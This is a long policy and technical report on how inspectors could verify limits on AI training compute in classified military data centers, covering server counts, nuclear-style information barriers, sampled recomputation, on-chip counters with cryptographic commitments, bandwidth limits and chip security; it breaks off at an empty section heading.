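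The list for the first room shows 20 servers. An inspector and an escort each count the covered servers, which are in five racks of four, and sign the same sheet. The inspector then picks one server. A technician switches it off, removes its storage drives and opens it behind a screen with a small window. The inspector can see the eight processor modules and their serial numbers through the window, and compares these numbers with the enclave's inventory while the other servers in the room keep running.

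The next room should contain no servers. The inspectors look for covered objects big enough to be servers and measure the walls, because a room that is two meters shorter inside than on the plan may have a false wall. If the escorts refuse entry to a room with space and power for 40 servers, the inspectors add 320 chips to the total. That brings the enclave's total to 1,280 chips, above the 1,000 allowed by the example clause, so the host has good reason to offer another way of checking.

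The inspectors also walk along the cable routes between the halls and look at where cables leave the building. They count the optical fibers and compare the total with the host's declaration. They can see whether a link exists but not how fast it is, because the speed depends mostly on the equipment at each end. A single pair of fibers can carry many times the MIRI draft's limit of 25 gigabits a second. The agreement would therefore do better to forbid undeclared fibers than to set a speed limit that inspectors would have to judge by eye.

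The inspectors never see a working screen, read a log or touch a storage drive. They can still learn things the host might prefer to keep private, such as the number of staff and the make of the servers. Fans also get louder when chips work harder, so a cautious host might run all the fans at full speed during the visit to hide the workload.

The report lists the rooms visited, the servers counted in each, the serial numbers checked, the links found and any refusals. It should not describe the enclave as compliant, since the inspectors saw only eight of the 20 rooms. If the host had hidden extra servers in one room, a single visit would have a 40 percent chance of finding them. Four visits, with eight rooms drawn anew each time, would raise that to 87 percent, provided the servers stayed in the building.

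### What the count leaves open

A matching count gives the other parties good evidence about the number of servers and weaker evidence about the chips inside them. The inspectors opened only one server per room, and the others could contain newer processors than those listed in the inventory. Opening more servers would help, but switching each one off interrupts the host's work. The visit also provides no information about chips in other buildings.

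The number of chips limits how much computation the enclave could have done between visits. At 50 percent utilization, 960 H100s can perform about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. If two visits three months apart find the same stock, and nothing passed through the gate in between, the enclave cannot have started and finished a training run of 10^25 FLOP in that time. It could have finished three runs of 10^24 FLOP, each as large as the MIRI draft's limit. It could also have begun a larger run months before the first visit, so the two visits would have to be part of a continuous record.

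The inspectors cannot tell what the chips were doing. A server training a model looks the same under its cover as one translating intercepted messages. Staff could also save a half-trained model to storage before the inspectors arrived, run ordinary work during the visit and resume training that evening. A stolen or forbidden model could be stored on a drive in the same room. To find any of this, the inspectors would have to measure the computing or look at the stored data, and the host's conditions for access rule out both.

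## Information barriers from warhead verification applied to classified training

Nuclear inspectors and inspectors of covered servers face a similar problem, because the measurement they need would also reveal the host's secrets. Weapons laboratories responded by developing information barriers, which display only an agreed result, and several of these barriers have worked on real plutonium. For AI training, researchers have published detailed designs and tested some of the parts, but a training run is harder to measure than plutonium.

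### Confirming a warhead without seeing its design

Suppose a treaty requires a state to dismantle 100 nuclear warheads, and the state presents 100 sealed containers. If some hold dummies, the state could keep that many real weapons. Inspectors with a good radiation detector could probably identify the dummies, because plutonium emits neutrons as well as gamma rays at characteristic energies. But the full readings could also reveal a warhead's exact composition, how much plutonium it contains and something about its shape.

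MacArthur's *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers* describes the task as proving that material is consistent with a declaration without revealing any of its classified characteristics. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear-armed states from helping others build weapons, so a nuclear-armed host could not lawfully show the readings to inspectors from most countries even if it wanted to.

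### From the sensor to the light

Between 1996 and 2002, Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative. Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative* explains that the two countries wanted a way to place material from their weapons under permanent IAEA monitoring while its form was still classified. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the resulting design.

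Staff put the closed container into a shielded chamber. A germanium detector records the energies of the gamma rays, which show the mix of plutonium isotopes, and a neutron counter supplies the other data needed to calculate the mass. Simple computers without hard drives analyze the readings. They run software from read-only memory and keep the readings in memory that loses its contents without power.

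Another unit compares the results with agreed thresholds and sends a yes or no for each result to a display through a one-way link. In a US-built version, the display was a row of red and green lights. The operator can only press a few switches. Metal shielding blocks radio signals, and if anyone opens a cabinet during a secret measurement, a "security watchdog" cuts the power, which erases the readings.

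The equipment also has an open mode, in which inspectors can see all the data from an unclassified sample. The watchdog is connected to the measuring equipment only through the power supply, so the analysis software receives no signal about which mode is in use. This makes it harder for a dishonest host to write software that works properly in open tests and gives false results in secret ones.

### Attributes and templates

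The Trilateral design checks attributes, which are general properties that a warhead's plutonium should have. The three agreed attributes were the presence of plutonium, a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, which indicates weapon-grade material, and a mass above a threshold. A large enough lump of weapon-grade plutonium would pass all three, so a green light does not prove that the container holds a warhead.

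A template check compares the item with a reference warhead, so it can detect much smaller differences. But the inspectors first need a reference they believe is genuine, perhaps one they have chosen from a deployed missile. If the check uses a stored measurement of that warhead, the two sides must also protect the record for as long as the inspections last, because it contains the design information the barrier is meant to hide.

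### Demonstrations at Los Alamos and Sarov

The United States showed a first system to Russian and IAEA experts at Los Alamos in June 1999. White (2012) writes in *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* that it measured the three attributes but that the US government had not approved it for secret items. In August 2000, a more advanced system at Los Alamos measured a real component of an American nuclear weapon in front of a Russian delegation. It checked six attributes in about an hour. The mass threshold was 500 grams, and the three new attributes were the plutonium's age, the absence of plutonium oxide and the symmetry of the object.

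Russia then built a jointly designed system and demonstrated it in June 2009 at Sarov, its main nuclear weapons laboratory, seven years after the Trilateral Initiative ended. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* still ranks the measurement method among the initiative's most important results.

The early prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared in secure mode but not in open mode. Engineers had no diagnostic information in secure mode, so they lost a lot of time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested letting only the host read error codes, through a one-way link that would reassure inspectors that nobody was tampering with the system.

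Between 2005 and 2008, an American team tried using commercial hardware and software wherever possible. White reports that this made the system easier to build but harder for inspectors to check. Its software came on a disc of about 400 megabytes and included a version of Windows, while each computer in the system from 2000 ran on roughly a floppy disk's worth of software.

### The UK-Norway Initiative

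Britain and Norway developed an information barrier together so that a country without nuclear weapons could help design a device it might later have to trust. They first tested two prototypes in the field in June 2009, during the rehearsal that used a cobalt source in place of a warhead (UK-Norway Initiative, 2010).

Norwegians played the inspectors in a second exercise, held at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010. The hosts would not discuss how the warhead container was built and said little about the room where the detector would stand. Norway and the United Kingdom reported in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) that the inspectors could not judge whether the host could fool the detector, and that they left without a plan for using it.

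In 2012, the team tested the device at Dounreay in Scotland on samples of real plutonium that weighed hundreds of grams each and had a range of isotopic ratios. The team then modified the device to improve its accuracy and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognized standard samples. The device is light, runs on batteries and shows only whether the proportion of plutonium-239 is above an agreed level. It could do this in a laboratory by 2015, but the two governments were still working out how to interpret a result from an unknown object in an operating weapons facility.

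### A test that never records the secret

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a template check that makes no secret measurement and so needs no electronics to guard one. It uses an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The method uses detectors filled with a gel that forms bubbles when neutrons pass through. Suppose a detector with nothing in front of it would collect 1,200 bubbles, and a genuine warhead would block enough neutrons to reduce that to 500. Before the inspection, the host privately exposes a detector until it contains 700 bubbles. The inspectors then put it behind the item and switch on the neutron source. If the item matches the reference, the total is about 1,200, the same as with no warhead in the way. If a fake lets through enough neutrons to add 600 bubbles,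 the total is 1,300, and the difference of 100 is well outside the normal random variation of about 35.

The host could try to cheat by preparing detectors that match its fakes. To prevent this, the inspectors decide at random which prepared set goes with which item, including the genuine reference. With nine fakes and one reference, the host has a one in ten chance that the only honest set ends up with the reference. If each mismatch had a 10 percent chance of escaping notice, the host's overall chance of success would be

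0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

Three independent rounds would reduce it to less than 1 percent. A host that cheats also risks exposing part of its real design, because the two images no longer cancel out.

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the method on an arrangement of steel and aluminum cubes under a metal hood, using seven detectors, one viewing angle and one neutron energy. An identical arrangement produced only random noise around the expected total of 1,191 bubbles. The test clearly detected a left-right swap, an added steel cube and a missing one. Replacing one steel cube with aluminum gave a less certain result, since noise alone would produce a deviation that large about 1.3 percent of the time. The researchers recommended a stricter criterion or repeated tests for such small changes.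 They have yet to show that the method works on plutonium.

Other physicists hide the design by putting a filter in the neutron beam. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, inspectors see only the combined effect of the object and a filter whose composition they don't know. One or two kilograms of plutonium in the filter would make their estimates of the object useless. But *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* describes the ideal protocol as unfinished after decades of research.

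### Why both sides have to trust the same device

The host needs to check that a barrier leaks nothing, which White calls certification, and the inspectors need to check that its green light is accurate, which White calls authentication. Each side would like to be the last to handle the device before it measures a secret object. The host may fear a hidden transmitter if the inspectors supply the device, while the inspectors may fear a hidden switch that turns the light green if the host supplies it. Once the device has measured a warhead, the host is unlikely to let anyone take it away for examination.

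The two sides could buy or build many copies of the device, choose one at random for use and take others apart. That would reveal a flaw in a few copies, but not an unrecognized flaw shared by all of them. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the trace chemicals in its silicon. The circuit layout stayed the same, and even an electron microscope would hardly show the difference. Cankaya concludes that three decades of arms control research have not produced mutually trusted electronics beyond extremely simple chips.

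Testing does not fully solve the problem either, because inspectors can check the device only on unclassified samples, which may differ a lot from a warhead. The bubble detectors avoid these difficulties because they contain no electronics. A record of AI training is digital from the start, so a barrier for it would have to use computers.

### What a barrier for classified training would do

The parts of a warhead barrier have rough equivalents for an enclave:

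| Part | Warhead | Classified training |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Neutrons and gamma rays | Job logs, network traffic, saved models, and the code and data for sampled steps |
| Processor | Calculates isotopes and mass | Reruns samples and adds up the FLOP behind each model |
| Threshold | For example, 500 grams of plutonium | For example, 10^25 FLOP |
| Question | Does the object have the agreed attributes? | Was any run above the threshold? |
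| Output | Red or green light | Yes, no or unresolved |

Suppose an enclave's logs list 12 training runs in three months, the largest of them 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Because the logs are only the host's claim, the barrier would compare them with the recorded traffic, rerun randomly chosen pieces of the work and check that the results match. It would also add to each run's total the compute used to train any earlier model it started from. If everything agreed, the inspectors would see "no", meaning that no run exceeded the threshold, but would not learn whether the largest run was just below it or a thousand times smaller.

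The agreement would have to fix the yes-or-no question in advance. If inspectors could choose a new threshold each time, they could work out the size of a secret run by repeatedly halving the range. Twenty answers are enough to distinguish a million possibilities. One fixed question every three months would reveal very little.

The barrier could also use a template check. An armed force that only runs models bought from companies could register a digital fingerprint of each one, and the barrier would confirm that samples of the enclave's output came from a registered model. This is simpler than measuring how much training took place, but it would not suit a unit that adapts models to its own secret data, because every adapted version would need a new entry.

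### The jointly verified data center

In the Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, hardware in each data center makes a fixed record of what happened there, and the neutral data center checks samples of it. The AI chips themselves could do the recording, since some leading ones already support confidential computing, which keeps data hidden from outsiders while producing evidence of the code that ran. Separate devices on the network could instead produce cryptographic commitments to all the traffic between machines. Harack and colleagues think these devices might take only several months of focused effort to develop and install, whereas new chip features would take several years to reach much of the world's stock of AI chips. They also say the cost and difficulty of using the network devices at large scale are unknown.

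In a check, the host would send the original data for a sample to the neutral center. Computers there would confirm that the data matches the earlier commitment, rerun the work and report whether the work followed the rules. Harack and colleagues also describe a version where the hardware locks the results of a training run with two keys, one from each side. The host could not use its new model until the check was over and the other side released its key. This would give a company a strong reason to cooperate, but an army is unlikely to let a rival delay a model it might need in a crisis.

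The data would be extremely sensitive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that rerunning work requires access to the code, which could sometimes be as secret as the location of nuclear weapons. The RAND paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* relies on reruns too, and it also lists as unsolved the problem of detecting code and data that a host has designed to pass a partial rerun while hiding a violation.

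### Checking samples inside the enclave

Cankaya would put the checking computers inside the host's own facility, so that secret data never leaves it, even in encrypted form. The design draws on earlier information barriers for warheads, including one called CIVET that analyzed detector readings on simple, fully inspectable hardware. The steps are:

1. Taps on the network cables turn the traffic into hashes, short codes that change completely if the data changes. Only the hashes go to the inspectors, and the host keeps the data.
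2. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The host must enter the matching data into a sealed room that may hold as few as three racks of computers.
3. The room contains at least three separate systems. The host trusts one, the inspectors trust another, and a third party supplies the last. Each reruns the work independently.
4. If all the systems agree, a short result leaves the room on an optical fiber that both sides can watch. The host's equipment receives and resends the signal to remove anything hidden in its timing or light.

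This arrangement uses several devices, each trusted by at least one side, instead of a single device trusted by both. Both sides need to inspect only simple optical parts, such as fiber splitters. Rerunning AI work still requires ordinary AI chips, which are far too complex to verify. In Cankaya's design, a small, trusted computer therefore sends these chips the task without the claimed answer. A compromised chip would have no answer to copy, so it could pass the check only by doing the calculation.

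The paper is a working draft that invites corrections, and it leaves important steps open, including how to install the equipment securely and power it. A drawback of keeping the checks in the host's building is that every monitored site needs its own heavily guarded room. Even so, this arrangement seems to suit an enclave better than a neutral data center would, since a military would find it easier to guard three racks than to send its code to a building it shares with a rival.

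### Measured results for recomputation

Running the same AI model twice on the same input often gives different answers. Computers round their results, so adding numbers in a different order can slightly change the total, and the order depends on how busy the machine is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 identical requests to a large model produced 80 different outputs, even though the model was set to always choose the most likely word.

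Karvonen and colleagues reduce the problem by giving the operator and the checker the same random seed, the starting value for a model's random choices as it generates text. More than 98 percent of tokens then match exactly. The checker measures how far the rest depart from its own calculation and decides whether rounding could explain the difference.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Finding a model compressed to 4-bit numbers, from its text alone | Near-perfect after 300 tokens |
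| The same, using compact records of the model's internal calculations | Near-perfect after 2 tokens |
| Extra work for the operator when checking text alone | None |
| Speed of the checker's calculation compared with writing the text | Often 3 to 5 times as fast |

"Near-perfect" here means a score above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The results were weaker when the operator and checker used different types of chips. For one of the two models tested that way, the method still found large changes but had trouble detecting a small change in the randomness setting. The internal records also have a gap, because an operator could write any text and then produce valid records for it.

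These experiments tested finished models, not training. Their methods would suit an enclave that only runs registered models. Training is harder to check because each step starts from the result of the last, so a tiny difference can grow over thousands of steps. The operator can repeat training exactly if it uses suitable software and records details such as the chip type, the software versions and how it divided the work. Thinking Machines, an AI company, reports that such software slows its training by about 5 percent. Cankaya has exactly reproduced a small language model's rounding on different hardware, but only for running the model, not training it, and with a slow proof of concept.

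Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for a sealed room, because the host would produce the proof itself, but they are still very slow. One system took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At one pass per token, proving a 2,000-token answer would take over 18 days, plus 23 days of preparation. Checking only a random sample would reduce the computation. However, the proofs work with whole numbers and do not easily reproduce the rounding on AI chips.

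### How many samples an enclave would need

Inspectors could sample computing time at random in the same way as the chips on an operator's register. Suppose each sample is one chip during one hour, and the host has to account for what the chip did. A secret run of 10^25 FLOP would use about 63 percent of everything that 1,000 H100s could do in a year at 50 percent utilization. Very few samples would be needed to have a 95 percent chance of finding it:

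| Size of secret run | Samples a year, 1,000 chips | Samples a year, 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 46 | 471 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3 | 46 |

The reruns would also take little compute. If the host saved the state of each training run every hour, checking one sample would mean repeating at most an hour's work by 1,000 chips. A single server with eight H100s could do that in 125 hours if the model fits in its memory, and could finish 46 checks in about eight months. That server would have less than 1 percent of the enclave's chips, which is in line with Cankaya's target for the cost of the whole system. The host would need a lot of storage for the saved states but could delete them after each round of checks.

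These numbers are based on the assumptions that a false claim always fails the check and that the host cannot hide any chip-hours. The second is more doubtful, because a host could say that a chip was idle during the sampled hour, which would leave nothing to rerun. A power meter would limit how often the host could claim this, but differences in efficiency between tasks would leave some room for cheating.

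### Where the comparison with warheads fails

Plutonium gives off radiation for thousands of years, so an inspector who doubts a result can measure the object again. A training run leaves only files, which the host can copy, alter or delete, and a finished model does not reliably show how much compute went into it. An information barrier for training would therefore have to record the enclave's work continuously from its first day. During a one-month gap in the recording, 1,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP.

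The host of an enclave also has to show that something did not happen anywhere in the building, which is harder than showing that something is in a container, as the host of a warhead does. Cankaya's taps would normally sit on the links in and out of groups of a few hundred chips, because the connections inside a group carry far more data. But 300 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP within one group in about 77 days, and the taps might record nothing suspicious until the host tried to move the finished model out. Inspectors would need additional checks, such as filling a machine's memory with random data to show that it holds nothing else.

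Researchers have yet to show that such checks work well enough. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists three possible standards for making sure that chips approved only for running models are not training them: accounting for more than 95 percent of the computation, wiping the memory every few minutes, or using recomputation to cut the capacity for hidden messages below 0.01 percent. The author knew of no prototype that met any of the three. More money may be coming. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support work on tools for pacing AI development.

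A military would probably object most to the equipment itself. The system at Los Alamos needed about an hour with a weapon component and had no connection to anything else in the laboratory. A network tap would stay on a classified network for years and handle everything that passed through it. More traffic produces more hashes, so unless the host sent them at a constant rate, a rise in their number could give warning of an operation, as power readings could. The computers in the sealed room would handle model weights and secret data, and Cankaya warns that a leak of just a few bits from there could matter. A rigged device could send one bit by failing deliberately, so the two sides would have to agree on how many failures to tolerate.

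Checks could also fail when the host had not cheated. If a software bug or a faulty chip caused one check in a thousand to fail, an enclave with 471 checks a year would have a 38 percent chance of at least one false alarm each year. The barrier could repeat the calculation if the host still had the data. If the results did not match again, the inspectors would want to see the code, and the host would have to choose between revealing it and leaving the accusation unanswered.

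## Chips that report only total compute

Counters inside the AI chips would need far less access to a military's code and data than network taps and checking computers, which would sit next to both. If every chip in an enclave kept a trustworthy count of its operations, the host could add up the counts and release only the total each month. No AI chip on sale in 2026 keeps a count that a rival could trust, but the method for adding up counts while keeping each one secret is well established, and some of the other parts exist.

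### How hardware attestation works

During production, the manufacturer gives a chip a private key, a secret number that should never leave it. Anyone may have the matching public key, and the manufacturer signs a certificate that links this public key to the chip. Attestation then takes four steps:

1. A verifier sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip attaches that number to a statement, such as the version of its firmware (the built-in software that controls it), and signs both with its private key.
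3. The verifier checks the signature with the public key, and checks the certificate to make sure the key belongs to a genuine chip.
4. The verifier compares the statement with what the agreement allows.

The random number stops the owner from replaying an old statement, and changing any digit of the statement would invalidate the signature. But a valid signature shows only which chip signed the statement. The statement could still be false if the owner had altered the software that wrote it.

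Secure boot guards against this by letting a chip start only with approved system software. The manufacturer usually approves the software, though *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests it may be possible to transfer this authority to the verifier. A military is unlikely to let a rival choose the software on its chips, so a treaty would probably require both sides to approve each version.

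### What AI chips can attest in 2026

Nvidia's H100 and its successors can sign statements about their identity, firmware and security settings as part of Confidential Computing, a feature that keeps data hidden while the chip processes it. Huawei, Google and Graphcore have also built or announced versions of this feature. Developers have released a limited tool that certifies which code and data produced a model.

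MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which an outside evaluator, AVERI, examined Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model in a protected environment. The environment started only after both parties had approved. AVERI could not inspect all the code because some was proprietary. It also had to trust Google, whose services signed and checked the attestation report. The protection added less than 5 percent in computing overhead.

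None of this tells a verifier how many operations a chip has performed. H100s do have counters for operations, memory use and traffic between chips, but their designers meant them for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning that it is plausible but has no working prototype. The paper compares three designs:

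| Design | How it would count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of small security blocks across the chip | Each deducts the chip's work from a licensed allowance | No single tamper-proof case protects them all |
| A separate processor in a sealed case with the AI chip | It monitors all instructions and data going in and out | A single point of failure, with an unknown cost in speed |
| The counters already on the chip | Firmware reads the existing totals | The easiest for a determined owner to defeat |

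The small blocks would take up little space. Ten thousand of them, with fewer than 40,000 transistors each, would use less than 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100.

A treaty counter would also have to keep its total when the chip loses power. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) assumes a log of the operations a chip performs after it powers on. If the log restarted at zero each time, a host could erase the record of a month's computation by switching the chip off and on.

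Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely. An enclave with 1,000 chips would not have to wait for wide deployment, because the parties could require that the first metered chips go there.

### Adding the counts without revealing them

A thousand separate counts would show a rival how an enclave divides its work. The host could instead release commitments, which fix each count without revealing it. Some kinds of commitment can also be added together.

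*Plug-in privacy for Smart Metering billing* (Jawurek, Johns and Kerschbaum, 2010) applies cryptographic commitments to household electricity billing. A meter that reports every 15 minutes can reveal when a family wakes up or leaves for work, but the supplier needs only the bill. In the proposed system, the meter signs a commitment to each reading. A separate device in the home calculates the bill and sends it to the supplier with the signed commitments but without the readings. The supplier can check the bill against the commitments, so it does not have to trust the device.

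In an enclave, the chips would take the place of the meter and the host's own computer would do the adding. The formula is

commitment = *g*^count × *h*^random number

where *g* and *h* are public base numbers and the random number keeps the count secret. Multiplying commitments adds their exponents, so the product is a commitment to the sum of the counts.

Suppose chips A, B and C have performed 12, 7 and 3 units of work in a month, where a unit is 10^20 FLOP. (A busy H100 at 50 percent utilization performs about 13.) Let *g* be 2 and *h* be 3, and let each result be the remainder after dividing by 47. For chip A, 2^12 × 3^5 is 995,328, which leaves a remainder of 9.

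| Chip | Count | Random number | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 5 | 9 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 36 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 37 |
| All three | 22 | 18 | 3 |

The host releases the three signed commitments (9, 36 and 37), the total of 22 and the combined random number of 18. Inspectors multiply the commitments to get 11,988, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 47. They then check that 2^22 × 3^18 leaves the same remainder, which shows that the total is correct without revealing the separate counts.

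Chip A's commitment of 9 does not reveal its count, because a count of 0 with a random number of 2 would also give 9. With numbers this small, a dishonest host could falsely claim a count of 0. Real systems use numbers about 77 digits long, and base numbers whose relationship nobody knows. No publicly known method can then find a second matching pair of count and random number in a practical amount of time on an ordinary computer.

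Jawurek and colleagues also multiply each reading by the price for that time of day without revealing the reading. An agreement that limits chip-hours could use the same step to convert between types of chip. If an enclave held H100s and chips 2.5 times as fast, the parties could multiply H100 hours by 2 and the faster chips' hours by 5.

*A Comprehensive Review on Privacy-Preserving Metering in Smart Grid* (2018) describes a version that combines many meters' commitments on the way to the utility. An enclave could combine the commitments from the eight chips in each server and release 125 values instead of 1,000, but the inspectors could no longer check each chip's signature themselves.

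The host worries instead that a rigged chip could hide stolen data in its commitments and signatures, which look random. To prevent this, the host could choose the random numbers, recalculate every commitment before releasing it, and require a type of signature that allows only one valid result for each message. It could also have the chips round their counts, since the last few digits might hide data too.

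### Hiding the total as well

If inspectors need to know only that the total is within the cap, the host can give them a range proof. Suppose the cap for the three chips is 30 units. Anyone can use the combined commitment to calculate a commitment to the unused allowance, 30 − 22 = 8, without learning the 22 or the 8. The host writes 8 as a five-digit binary number, 01000, and makes a separate commitment to each digit. It then proves that every digit is a 0 or a 1 and that the digits together represent the unused allowance.

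Five binary digits can represent only the numbers from 0 to 31. If the chips had performed 35 units against an allowance of 30, the unused allowance would be −5, which five binary digits could not represent. The cryptocurrency Monero already uses range proofs to show that hidden payments are not negative.

The method can also check totals over time, because commitments from different months can be multiplied together. The example clause allows 4 million H100-equivalent hours in any 365 days. Each month, inspectors could multiply the last twelve monthly commitments, and the host could prove that the total they represent is below 4 million hours. As with the devices that check warheads, inspectors would get only a yes or no answer, without learning how much compute was used in any single month.

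### Getting the report out of an air-gapped site

An air-gapped site has no connection to outside networks. The host could send its report over a one-way optical link, with only a transmitter inside and only a receiver outside, or carry it to the boundary room on a disc. A signed commitment is about 100 bytes, so a report from 1,000 chips would be about 100 kilobytes, and the host's staff could check all of it before release. The inspectors' random number also has to enter the site, but an officer could type it in from a sheet of paper.

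The disc seems the better choice for a monthly report. A permanent cable would save little work, and security officers would have to make sure it never carried anything else.

Monthly reports would be frequent enough for an enclave with 1,000 H100s, but not for one with 10,000, which could start and finish a run of 10^25 FLOP between two reports.

A monthly total can still reveal an operation. Suppose an enclave normally keeps 300 of its 1,000 chips busy, which adds up to 216,000 chip-hours in 30 days. If all 1,000 ran for three days before an attack, the total would rise by 23 percent. Two weeks of planning at full capacity would more than double it. An energy total would rise by a smaller percentage, because idle chips still draw power.

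As with meter readings, delaying the report would make the total less useful as a warning of an operation, though a rival could still compare past totals with past operations and learn what preparations look like. Running pointless calculations in quiet months would keep the total steady but use up the annual allowance. A range proof avoids both problems by showing that the total is within the allowance without revealing the total itself.

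### Chips missing from the total

The host could leave a chip out of the sum, so inspectors have to compare the signatures with a complete inventory. They could count any chip that failed to report as having run at full speed all month. Each public key in the inventory should come from the attestation check at the inspected site where the chip was previously held. Otherwise, the host could invent a chip with a low count and report it in place of a heavily used one.

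Cryptography cannot add up the compute of chips that inspectors do not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as the compute needed for a violation falls, searching for hidden chips will become unworkable before tracking chips or monitoring known sites does.

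### One large run or many small ones

At 50 percent utilization, the 4 million hours in the example clause come to about 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That could be one training run, 7,200 runs of 10^21 FLOP, or a year of translating intercepted messages. If the training threshold is 10^25 FLOP, the total rules out a forbidden run within the year, although a run that continued into the next year could pass the threshold. If the threshold is 10^24 FLOP, the total could include up to seven forbidden runs.

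An agreement could avoid the question by banning all training in enclaves. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying mainly on checks that chips run only permitted models. Lui writes that it is arguably harder to check that training stays below a FLOP limit, but that this approach would let some training continue. A military that adapts models to its own secret data would need an agreement that limits training rather than banning it.

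*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a way to measure the computation that went into each model. A guarantee processor beside every AI chip would attach a signed receipt to each result the chip passed on, recording how much computation had produced that result. Tracing the receipts back to the start of training would give a model's total without counting any computation twice.

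In the three-chip example, suppose chip B sent data to chip A while chip C worked alone. A model on A could have used at most 12 + 7 = 19 units of work, and a model on C at most 3, so no model could have used all 22. But the guarantee processor would handle everything that passed between the chips, so a military would object to it for the same reasons it would object to a network tap.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further, proposing tamper-proof hardware that stops a chip when it reaches a FLOP limit. It acknowledges that developers might evade the limit by splitting up their tasks. An army is unlikely to accept chips that could stop during a war, so counters that only report total compute would probably be easier to agree on.

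### Limits on links between chips

Slow connections between groups of chips would make a large training run much harder, whatever the chips' total compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* works through an example based on Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta trained on groups of 128 H100s.

At each training step, every group has to share its proposed change to each parameter. At two bytes per parameter, that is about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second. A group that only runs the model needs to receive about 85 kilobytes of text a second, so training needs about 1.5 million times as much data per second.

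Newer methods reduce this advantage. Groups can train separately for many steps before sharing results, and can compress what they send. Scher and Thiergart assume that each technique could cut the traffic a hundredfold, which would leave 13.1 megabytes a second. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes a second, about one hundredth of that.

At this speed, loading the model would take 75 days, so the host would need short periods of faster transfer, perhaps once every 48 hours. The limit could also rule out work with images and video, which are much larger than text. A military that uses AI to study satellite and drone imagery would then have a serious objection. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping most groups to text and watching the others more closely, but an enclave's owner might refuse the extra monitoring.

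With the limit in place, an enclave of 1,000 H100s would behave more like eight separate clusters. One group of 128 would need almost five years to reach 10^25 FLOP, compared with 230 days for all 1,000 together. That group could still reach 10^24 FLOP in about six months. The limit would also do little to slow reinforcement learning if most of the compute went into generating attempts rather than updating the model.

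### Weaknesses in secure chips

The security features on AI chips protect businesses from thieves and from one another. A compute counter used for a treaty would have to resist tampering by the government that owns the facility, which would have years to study the hardware unobserved.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* says such features have a mixed record at best. Individual researchers with small budgets have defeated leading companies' protections. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for Confidential Computing and for establishing trust in a chip. Companies also have a commercial reason to favor speed over security. They often cannot fix hardware flaws after production, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

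These problems are smaller for an enclave, where replacing 1,000 chips would cost about $30 million. Baker and colleagues also recommend giving security functions a dedicated part of the chip, which leading AI chips lack.

Ansari argues that no chip can be completely tamper-proof, so the standard should be that tampering leaves evidence, as in nuclear inspections. Inspectors could look for this evidence on the chips that leave the enclave for destruction, but they would need to choose some of those chips themselves.

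### The dispute over back doors

A back door is a hidden way to access or control a device. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in advanced chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches.

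The best known US proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. It would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location, so the government could detect smuggling. In one method, a chip sends signed replies to servers in known places, and the servers time them. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds of the server's request must come from a chip no more than 200 kilometers away. The method works only if the chip's private key stays secret.

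Location checks could help track inspected chips under an AI agreement. They would not work inside an air-gapped enclave, because chips there cannot communicate with outside servers.

A counter needs no location function or remote control, but the dispute shows how hard it would be to introduce a counter. A Chinese enclave full of Nvidia chips would depend on keys and firmware from an American company. If it held Huawei chips instead, American inspectors would have to trust counts from a Chinese company. Either government could reasonably suspect that the other had influenced the design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that extensive disclosure of chip designs and physical checks of the finished hardware might help, but methods for comparing a scanned chip with its design still need research.

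### Meters outside the chip

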